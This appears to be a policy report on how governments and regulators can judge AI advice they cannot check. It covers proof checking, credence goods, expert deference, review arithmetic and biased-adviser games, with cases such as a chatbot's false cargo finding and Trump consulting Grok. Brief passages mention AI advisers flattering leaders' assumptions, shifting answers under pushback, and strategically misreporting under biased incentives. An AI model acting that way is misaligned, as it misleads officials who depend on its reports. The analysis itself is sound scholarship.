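# Government oversight of AI advice that officials cannot evaluate

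## What is the problem with AI advice that officials cannot evaluate?

Governments use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a growing share of their work, and many also regulate the companies that build those systems. In either role, officials may have to act on answers they cannot evaluate. Ministers have always relied on engineers, doctors and economists who knew more than they did. AI systems widen this problem because the same system will advise on nearly anything, and in parts of mathematics the best systems have now gone further than any human expert.

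Suppose an AI system gives a minister two documents that nobody in the ministry could have written. One is a proof that a railway's signalling software can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. The other is a forecast of how the people of another country will react if the minister's government sends soldiers to seize their president. The ministry's lack of expertise hardly matters for the proof, because if it is written in a formal language, a clerk can run a program that checks every step. No such program exists for the forecast, and the minister must decide whether to send the soldiers before anyone can see how people react.

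Both documents have real counterparts. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) retold a TIME report in which an unnamed official described Donald Trump asking the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their leader, weeks before he ordered it. The most striking proof so far is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, worked it out with Claude, the company's model, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), there was no paper to read, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Alpöge's reason, reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

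No person could have read that proof overnight, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result the next day. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), one independent checking program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another in a little over three. They could do this because a formal proof, as Hales (2026) defined it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so no step requires insight. But the programs cannot confirm that the theorem is the one the minister wanted. Somebody competent still has to read the lines that define a train, a signal and a stretch of track, and compare them with the actual railway.

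The minister can check the proof but not the forecast, even though the minister can follow every sentence of the forecast and would not understand the first line of the proof.

### Advice, deference and oversight

In this report, *advice* means any answer, forecast, recommendation or draft that an official uses to make a decision that is formally their own. For example, a list of bombing targets is advice if an officer has to approve it, however quickly they do so.

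*Checkable advice* is advice whose correctness a less expert person can confirm with a reasonable amount of time and money. A proof can qualify, and so can a remark that a budget table counts the same pension payment twice, since a clerk can compare the two rows. An estimate that would take a team of auditors six months to confirm is of little use to an official who must sign on Friday.

An *epistemic asymmetry* is a gap in knowledge or ability so large that the person receiving advice cannot judge its content. Knowing less than an adviser does not by itself create one, since a minister who could never have designed a tax may still follow the arithmetic when an economist lays it out. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) likens the gap between some AI systems and their users to the gap between experts and laypeople, who trust doctors, lawyers and auditors often without understanding the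 exact reasons for their advice. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's philosophical definition of an epistemic authority, under which somebody is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time. An AI system might therefore be an authority on protein chemistry for a health minister but not for a chemist, and it might not be an authority on street protests for either of them.

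Jäger's definition also requires the person to believe *truly* that the adviser is in a much better position to know. This condition matters in government because an official who believes this falsely has no authority to rely on, and may not be able to tell that the belief is false.

*Deference* is acting on advice because of its source, without judging the reasons for it oneself. A patient who takes tablets because the doctor prescribed them is deferring, but one who reads the trials and agrees with them is not, even if they have misread the trials. In practice, deference and judgment can be hard to tell apart. An official may find an AI system's well-written argument convincing and feel that they have judged it, but that feeling is weak evidence of judgment if they could not have spotted a mistake in the argument.

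*Oversight* is the power and ability to examine, question, correct or stop what an adviser or a regulated body does. An overseer can easily have the power without the ability. A parliamentary committee, for example, may have the legal right to demand a company's test results but no staff who can tell whether the tests were any good. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, took from the political scientist Mark Bovens a division of accountability into three parts: the body's reasoning is open to view, it must justify itself to somebody, and it suffers consequences for poor performance. Rules can establish all three, but each also needs a person who can recognise a bad justification or poor performance.

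### Principals, agents and credence goods

Economists and political scientists have studied relationships like these for decades as *principal-agent* problems. The principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it than the principal does. A car owner is a principal whose agent is the mechanic, and a legislature is a principal whose agent is the central bank it sets up. The agent may be careless or want something different from what the principal wants, and the principal cannot watch closely enough to find out.

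Part of the problem is that advice officials cannot evaluate is a *credence good*, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced this category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts it with goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Car repairs are the standard example of a credence good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* describes a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had needed changing, so the customer cannot tell whether the repair was necessary. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix is in the same position. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes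 that customers still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

Bad outcomes can also be misleading. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was perfectly healthy at the last check-up, so the toothache does not show that the dentist was negligent.

The forecast about the crowds seems closer to the wine, because officials can see after the operation whether people cheered. But if the AI system put the chance of cheering at 70 per cent, one crowd's reaction cannot show whether that figure was right. Officials would need many similar forecasts to judge it, and governments seize presidents too rarely to collect them. A *recommendation* to go ahead is fully a credence good, because its quality depends on what would have happened had the government held back, which nobody can observe. The same is true of a warning that officials heed. If they tighten security and no attack follows,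 they cannot tell whether they prevented one or whether none was coming.

The theory of credence goods began with fraud, so the comparison with AI needs some care. A mechanic profits from selling unneeded brake shoes. An AI system earns nothing from its advice, although the company behind it charges for the system and benefits when customers come back. But the buyer's problem does not depend on dishonesty. An official who cannot evaluate advice is just as stuck when the adviser is sincerely wrong as when the adviser cheats, and cannot tell which is happening.

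### The government as user and as regulator

A government can meet this gap from two directions, and discussions of AI policy often treat only one.

As a *user*, a government takes AI advice in its own decisions. The largest example to date is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers no doubt worked in parallel, but the rate suggests that they had little time to question each target.

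Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. In the view of Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, leaders had conflated generating as many potential high-value targets as possible, which the targeting systems were used to do, with determining whether more strikes would bring victory, which the systems did not address. This is one analyst's reading of a war that is still going on, and people made the same mistake about bombing campaigns when they chose targets by hand. But it shows how one piece of advice can combine claims that can be checked with claims that cannot. An analyst with satellite pictures and enough time can confirm that a building is a missile depot. Nobody could confirm in February that destroying it would help end the war, and a very long list of well-identified depots is no evidence that it would.

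As a *regulator*, the government has to judge AI systems and the companies that make them. For example, an agency may have to decide whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The developer has the model, its training records and staff who know its quirks, while the agency has only the developer's report and perhaps a few weeks of access to the model, whose answers it must then interpret. In the United States, even this depends partly on developers' goodwill. According to Tomazin, the accord that technology leaders released after a White House lunch in September 2026 relies largely on self-policing rather than binding federal rules.

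Officials who cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one and officials who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one both lack expertise. Governments usually solve this by hiring people who know more. That works less well once the most capable source of technical help is an AI system, because the regulator then gets its expertise from the firms it regulates. These officials also rely on each other. A defence ministry may trust a model partly because a regulator has cleared it, and if the regulator based its decision on the developer's tests, the ministry is indirectly trusting the developer without knowing it.

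Officials who use AI advice have one advantage over officials who regulate AI. A minister who distrusts a forecast can ignore it and decide as ministers did before. A regulator who declines to judge a model in effect approves it, at least where companies may release models unless someone stops them.

Rost argued that the gap also undermines the layered safeguards that governments normally rely on. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulatory agencies because they can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the powers back. A sufficiently superior AI system risks reversing this relationship, because it would understand those delegating to it far better than they understood it. Checks that used to be independent would then start to fail together, because they all depend on being able to see what the agent is doing. Rost was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence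 with formal authority to govern, but the point about shared capacity also applies to less capable systems. If nobody outside an AI company can evaluate a model's test results, then the auditor, the committee and the judge all lack the same ability, and adding a fourth reviewer who also lacks it does not help.

### An old dependence and a new adviser

The German sociologist Max Weber described a similar problem early in the twentieth century, when he observed that a politician in charge of trained officials is in the position of an amateur facing experts. In a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, he attributed the officials' power to two kinds of knowledge. They had technical training, and they knew the facts of each case, which they learned through their office and could keep from parliament by declaring them secret. As a remedy, Weber proposed a parliamentary right of inquiry,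 with experts answering under oath in front of the officials concerned.

Weber's remedy depended on a condition he had no reason to spell out, which was that if a deputy could not follow the ministry's engineer, another engineer could. The two could then argue in front of the committee until the deputy saw where they disagreed. Expert knowledge was scarce, but it was spread over many people who had different teachers and employers and were often glad to prove each other wrong.

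AI advice strains that premise in several ways. A general-purpose model will answer questions on fisheries, artillery and pensions within the same minute, and if the treasury and the central bank both consult it, they may agree only because they used the same model. Its writing is also equally fluent on subjects where it is reliable and subjects where it is not. Current chatbots readily express doubt, contrary to Lange's claim that AI systems show neither the hesitation nor the self-doubt that often reveal when a human expert is out of their depth. But a reader who cannot judge the answer cannot judge the stated doubt either. Fluency poses a further danger to people in power. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warned that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with "the authority of objective analysis".

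The quantity of AI output is another problem. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once. Torres, citing *Quanta Magazine*'s coverage, noted that most of them came from a single prompt. Neither academic referees nor civil servants work at anything like that speed.

In some fields, there may now be no better-informed human to call as a witness. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The Riemann proof followed ten weeks later. Alpöge (2026), who had prepared for the problem since student days, wrote of the final stretch that "Claude far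 outpaced me".

A smaller episode from the same day may better illustrate how people now use AI to check human work. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reported that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had written in with problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models.

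Mathematics is unusual because mathematicians can use a checker to establish that a theorem holds before they understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted results announced that day in order of how far people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. A cabinet that asks an AI system how a foreign population will behave has no such checker, and the system's record in number theory is very little evidence that its answer is right. But if the cabinet refused all advice it could not check, it would also have to reject the advice of most of its human experts.

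## When is it reasonable to follow advice one cannot check?

Most of what an educated person believes about medicine or physics rests on somebody else's word. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such beliefs can be rational even when the believer could never understand the evidence for them.

Suppose an engineer has evidence that a dam is safe. The minister responsible has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that the engineer does. Hardwig held that this gives the minister a good, if odd, reason to believe the dam is safe. If the minister hears that the engineer spent four months on the inspection, that is evidence that the engineer knows the subject, but it does not strengthen the case for the dam's safety, which rests on the same measurements. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agreed that experts depend on one another but rejected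 the idea that such trust involves no evidence for the claim itself. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the minister, who has to investigate the engineer in either case.

Hardwig's main argument was that it would be absurd to call beliefs held on trust irrational. People would then become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder beliefs than those who deferred. Physicists' beliefs would also count as irrational. Hardwig described a 99-author paper on short-lived particles, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

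Hardwig concluded from this that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. The exceptions are that the expert may be lying, have a stake in the answer or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument and find the fault. When the experts themselves disagree and ranking them does not settle the matter, Hardwig thought the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis, but ministers often have to choose.

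In *Authority*, Willard (1990) applied a similar argument to public decisions, noting that deferring to experts is presumptively rational but has the drawback of closing the debate.

Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and the layperson needs good reason to think that the adviser has done the necessary inquiry. An engineer's signed inspection report is usually good reason to think that the inspection took place. A language model can write an equally convincing report without opening any files, so an official has to establish separately what the system did, for example from a log of the documents it retrieved. A complete log would show that the system had the evidence, but not whether it used the evidence well.

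### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) argues that trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig made it. It asks how novices could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of the five work much better than others for an AI adviser.

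A novice can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only somebody in the field can tell whether they are true. But the novice can see whether two experts answer each other's points. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman was warier of relying on quickness and polish, since a well-coached witness has those too.

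This kind of evidence is weak when the adviser is a language model. A model will reply to any objection within seconds, so officials will hardly ever see it run out of answers, as a human expert might. Showing officials the model's reasoning may not help either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible step-by-step reasoning encourages people to see a model as intellectually superior and to defer to it. Officials can still check claims that need no expertise, such as whether a cited statute exists. Finding a false one is a good reason for suspicion, but confirming that such claims are true gives little evidence about the rest of the argument.

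Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman used probability theory to show when. Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. A minister who initially thinks both answers equally likely should be 80 per cent confident in yes after the expert says yes. If a second, equally reliable expert works independently and also says yes, the minister's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one says, the minister's confidence should stay at 80 per cent, however many others do the same.

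More exactly, let H be the claim, X the first expert's belief in it and Y the second's. Y adds support only if

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who copies the first expert 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the truth, adds none. The second expert's agreement can be informative if they reach the answer separately, or if they examine the first expert's reasons and are capable of rejecting them.

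Ten copies of one AI model are close to Goldman's example of a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. Different models may also share mistakes (correlated error). Asking a second model to look for faults in the first one's answer is therefore more promising than asking it for another answer, but only if the second model would find a fault if there were one.

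Goldman treated *credentials* as a form of agreement, because a degree or licence records that established experts found the holder competent. The AI equivalents, benchmark scores and a regulator's clearance, have two weaknesses that a medical licence mostly lacks. First, it is much less clear for a model than for a doctor what a score on one set of questions implies about the next set. People who can answer hard medical questions can nearly always answer easy ones, so a doctor who passes the examinations can be expected to know many things the examiners did not ask. Second, a developer may replace the model behind a government service while the test results still describe the old one.

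On *interests and biases*, Goldman cited a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that their analysts distorted anything. But a novice can find and use these figures without knowing any pharmacology.

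The company that profits from AI software also decides what the software learns to do. This can create a conflict of interest, although Lange suggested that AI authorities operate without social or economic pressures, which might reduce such conflicts. An official can easily find out that a developer would profit from lighter regulation, but it is much harder to find out whether that has affected the model's answers about regulation.

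Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. He argued that a novice can check some past answers without the expertise needed to judge the present one, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 hardly anybody could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to look up and see. Somebody who keeps getting such things right must know something, even if the novice has no idea how they do it.

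A track record can be easier to establish for an AI adviser than for a human one, because officials can put thousands of questions to the same model in an afternoon. The record is only useful if the questions resemble the ones the government will ask, if the model could not have learned the answers in training, and if there are enough cases to tell skill from luck. For example, a test that asks the model to forecast past street protests fails the second condition if the model was trained on newspapers from the following week.

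### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

An official who consults an AI system with an excellent record in some field may still have their own opinion, and philosophers disagree about what the official should do with that opinion. *Preemptionists*, the best known being Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's view should replace one's own reasons. Supporters of the *total evidence* view hold that the authority's word is one very weighty reason to consider along with the others.

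The main argument for replacement is accuracy. Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the official is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 32 cases out of 100 on average. The system will be right in 28.5 of those, or about 89 per cent, and the official in 3.5. An official who sometimes sides with their own opinion will therefore do worse than one who always follows the system, unless they can tell in which disagreements they are right.

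Lange granted that this argument is appealing but raised three objections, each of which he thought more serious for AI than for human authorities. First, an authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and a system's good statistics may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. Second, people who get their information through AI systems may be unable to notice when those systems have gone wrong. Third, a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict is left without reasons.

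His alternative is a rule with exceptions. The user should defer to a recognised AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

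This is closer to preemptionism than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the user simply defers outside the four exceptions. Unlike in preemptionism, though, the official must keep thinking about the question in order to notice an exception. The fourth exception seems the most useful in government. If an ambassador has just phoned to say that the foreign president is ill, the minister knows something that was not in any model's training data. But the minister also has to judge whether the news matters, which Hardwig would have left to the expert. Lange allows the user to give the system the new fact and ask again, which is sensible as long as the official remembers that a chatbot may change its answer just because someone pushed back.

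The first condition is hard to meet. Lange concluded that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, but that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close. A general chatbot in a ministry has not been validated in this way for most of the questions officials ask it. Under Lange's rule, officials would therefore withhold deference most of the time, which leaves open how much weight the answers deserve.

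Lange took this up in a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*. He accepted the argument of Sedlakova and colleagues that mental health chatbots cannot meet the conditions for epistemic trust, but observed that patients will treat the chatbots' answers as reasons anyway. He proposed that users give the answers weight in proportion to the system's demonstrated reliability. The proposal also suits officials, but it again requires someone to have demonstrated that reliability.

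Other philosophers have disputed whether an AI system can be an authority at all. In the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Moti Mizrahi criticised attempts to accommodate "artificial epistemic authorities". Rico Hauswald, who had assessed the case for such authorities, replied by asking why there should not be reliable "bullshit machines". In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) responded to a similar criticism by Boisseau, arguing that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

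Hauswald's question does not depend on any theory of machine minds: an official can rely on a thermometer without believing that it understands heat.

### When does human review help?

Governments commonly settle the matter in practice by having an official review the system's answers and override the bad ones. Whether this improves accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *h* the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong answer, and *f* the probability that the reviewer wrongly overrides a right one. If every justified override produces the right answer, review helps only when

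(1 − p)h > pf.

The left side is the share of cases the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer turns from right to wrong. Rearranging shows that review improves accuracy only when *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *f*).

To illustrate, if a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and overrides 2 per cent of right ones, review reduces errors only when the advice is right less than 93.75 per cent of the time. Experiments have to establish the real rates.

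| Accuracy of the advice | Errors corrected per 100 cases | New errors per 100 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 1.6 | 84.4% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 91.2% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 94.6% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 1.98 | 97.3% |

The reviewer is equally competent in every row. Review becomes harmful only because better advice leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly change. If a government introduces human review when its system is right 80 per cent of the time, the same staff following the same procedure could be making decisions worse after a few upgrades to the system.

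The ceiling of 93.75 per cent depends on the generous assumption that every justified override ends in the right answer. This holds for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But a reviewer who correctly rejects a budget forecast still has to come up with a better one. If only half of justified overrides end in the right answer, the ceiling drops to about 88 per cent.

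Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some government errors do much more harm than others. Suppose advice on 10,000 housing benefit decisions is right 95 per cent of the time. Of the 500 wrong answers, ten would make a family homeless, and each of those does 100 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. The reviewer corrects 150 of the 500 but also replaces 190 right answers with ordinary mistakes. Measured by accuracy, review has added 40 errors.

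If the 150 corrections include three of the ten disasters, review has prevented 447 units of harm and caused 190, so it was well worth having. If they include none of the ten, it has prevented 150 and caused 190. The reviewer's catch rate is 30 per cent in both cases. An agency that reports only this average omits the catch rate for disasters, which determines whether its reviewers are useful. Because disasters are rare, the agency may need many thousands of cases to estimate that rate.

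An average accuracy rate can also hide differences between easy and hard questions. Advice that is right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right 99 per cent of the time on the easier half of cases and 91 per cent on the harder half. With the same reviewer, checking only the harder half gains 0.44 correct answers per 100 cases overall, while checking everything loses 0.4. Reviewing less may therefore give better results, if somebody can identify the hard cases in advance. Lange's four exceptions are in effect an attempt to identify them, since they specify when the official should stop deferring.

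The same arithmetic supports the preemptionists when the reviewer has only a feeling that the answer is wrong, but it counts against them when the reviewer has information the system lacks, because *h* can then be high while *f* stays low.

### Advisers with interests of their own

So far the adviser's mistakes have been accidents, but an adviser may also want a different decision from the one the official wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an adviser can credibly convey.

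Suppose a region needs flood defences costing anything from nothing to £1 billion, with every figure equally likely. An agency knows the true figure, but the treasury does not. The treasury wants to spend exactly what is needed, and the agency wants to spend £50 million more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the amount it wants. The agency can say whatever it likes without penalty, and the treasury cannot verify it. In units of £1 billion, the agency's bias *b*, the extra amount it wants to spend, is 1/20.

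Exact figures cannot be credible here. If the treasury believed them, the agency would add £50 million to each. If the treasury then subtracted £50 million, the agency would add £100 million, and so on. Vague statements that give only a broad category can be credible, because they rule out small exaggerations. The agency must choose either the true category or the next one up, which may bring more money than even the agency wants.

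With this bias, at most three messages can be credible. "Low" covers needs up to about £133 million, "medium" covers needs from there to about £467 million, and "high" covers the rest, up to £1 billion. The treasury spends the midpoint of the reported category, which is about £67 million, £300 million or £733 million. If the true need is at the first cutoff, £133 million, the agency would like £183 million. That is equally far from £67 million and £300 million, so the agency is indifferent between "low" and "medium". It prefers "low" if the need is below that cutoff and "medium" if it is just above.

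This indifference at the boundaries makes each category 4*b*, or £200 million, longer than the one below it. Three categories therefore have lengths of *x*, *x* + 200 and *x* + 400, which must add up to 1,000, so *x* is about 133. A fourth category would not fit, because the added lengths alone would total 1,200. When the bias reaches 1/4, each category would have to be £1 billion longer than the last, so even two would not fit. The agency's advice then conveys no information, and the treasury spends £500 million whatever the agency says. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

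Three messages is the maximum. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the treasury ignores the agency and the agency has no reason to say anything informative. Both sides prefer the equilibrium with three messages, where the treasury's typical error (the root mean square) is about £126 million, compared with £289 million with no advice.

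The treasury would do better still by letting the agency decide. The agency would overspend by at most £50 million each time, a smaller loss than the treasury suffers by relying on three vague messages. Deferring to an adviser with a small bias can therefore be more reasonable than listening sceptically, but only if the treasury is right about how small the bias is.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like the agency in this game. Eight models played the adviser over 39,569 logged calls, and each was told the true state, its bias and the payoffs. The models typically reported the true number plus their bias rather than a vague category, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum.

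This is better than the theory predicts, but it does not guarantee candour. When the prompt mentioned how many categories the equilibrium had, the reasoning models stated a correct category in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. They were evidently capable of the strategic behaviour but did not adopt it unprompted. Training could also make an adviser convey more or less. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) found that advisers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) can achieve higher payoffs than the best equilibrium allows, even when their preferences differ from the receiver's. The 1982 limits describe fully strategic players, which an AI adviser need not be.

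All of these results depend on the official knowing the bias. If a model recommends spending £600 million, the right figure is £550 million if the model is biased upwards by £50 million, and £650 million if it is biased downwards by the same amount. An official who knows only that the model is biased cannot correct the recommendation. The problem is worse with a strategic adviser, because the boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high" depend on the bias *b*. The official does not know what "high" covers, or whether the bias is so large that "high" conveys no information.

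Requiring advisers to disclose their interests may help people allow for bias, but it can also do harm. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, people partly discounted a recommendation when they knew the expert was biased towards it, as the theory predicts. But Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared advisers who must reveal their bias with advisers who need not, and found many situations in which both adviser and listener do better without disclosure. One reason is that a strongly biased adviser can communicate more precisely when the listener is unsure of the bias.

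*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes another way disclosure can backfire. A listener who has learned that an expert is biased upwards takes the expert's silence as a sign that the true value is low, and acts on that suspicion, even though the expert may simply not know the value.

In these models, the adviser knows its own bias. A developer may not know which way its AI model is biased on flood defences, and so could not disclose the bias even if the law required it. The bias may also differ from one subject to the next. If the true costs become known later, officials can compare them with the AI's past estimates and correct for a consistent bias, but they cannot do this for questions whose answers never become known.

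A second adviser can help in theory. Wolitzky describes a case in which the official follows two advisers when they agree and, when they disagree, does something both dislike. Each adviser then has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. This assumes there is one such action for every situation, which Wolitzky warns is not necessarily realistic. The two advisers also could not be copies of the same model.

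## What does deference to AI advice look like inside governments?

Officials can ask about an adviser's record or interests only if they know who the adviser is. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose main finding came from a chatbot. Officials discovered this when military aircraft were already in the air.

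### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). According to Ynet's detailed retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence from government databases, and falsely concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

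CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its access to classified databases suggests it ran on a government network, but that would not have made it more reliable. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This step may have added no new errors, but it made the existing one much harder to see. Schuler (2026) wrote in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The format suggested that a trained person had examined the evidence, which a printout of the chat would not have done.

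The report then circulated through the military. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to board. They were presumably relying on the analyst, who was relying on the chatbot. The report looked more established with each new reader but was no more likely to be true, because none of them had checked the manifest.

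Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN's own wording, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits officials. The difference matters because an analyst who catches their own mistake is a much better safeguard than a commander who catches it with boarding teams waiting. If the late check was prompted by a hunch rather than being a routine step before any boarding, the next false report could get through.

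The analyst could have checked this advice by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest data, or by asking one of the government's nuclear specialists whether the goods had any use in a weapon. Such specialists are useful because people make this mistake too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the CIA judged that a shipment of aluminium tubes was meant for uranium centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. CNN could not find out what the Chinese ship was carrying, so it is hard to say whether the chatbot's mistake was subtle or absurd.

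An alarming finding of this kind needs a check even when the system is very accurate. Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear weapons parts, and that a chatbot flags 99 per cent of those cargoes and 0.5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 cargoes it will flag about one that contains parts and 50 that don't, so a flagged cargo has about a 2 per cent chance of containing them. If the military already had good reason to suspect the ship, and one in 100 ships suspected on such grounds carries parts, the chance rises to 67 per cent. The commanders therefore needed to know why anybody had looked at this ship, as well as what the chatbot had concluded.

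All of this rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, two said that aircraft were in the air, and one source confirmed both. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and that US Central Command did not respond at first. Still, four sources who agree on the main events are a fairly strong basis for a story about classified operations. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

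### The president and Grok

The evidence is thinner for the best-known case of AI advice to a head of government. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME magazine profile (Cortellessa, 2026), relies on one unnamed official for its account of an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. Trump spent hours there with Elon Musk, asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate.

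TIME reported that Trump asked Grok how people would react to Maduro's capture. He ordered the capture the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that he "came away thinking Grok was ingenious". Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange.

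Nobody could have confirmed the forecast in December, though Venezuela specialists at the State Department and the intelligence agencies could have offered a second opinion. The celebrations afterwards were weak evidence that Grok is a good forecaster, even though they seemed to confirm this forecast.

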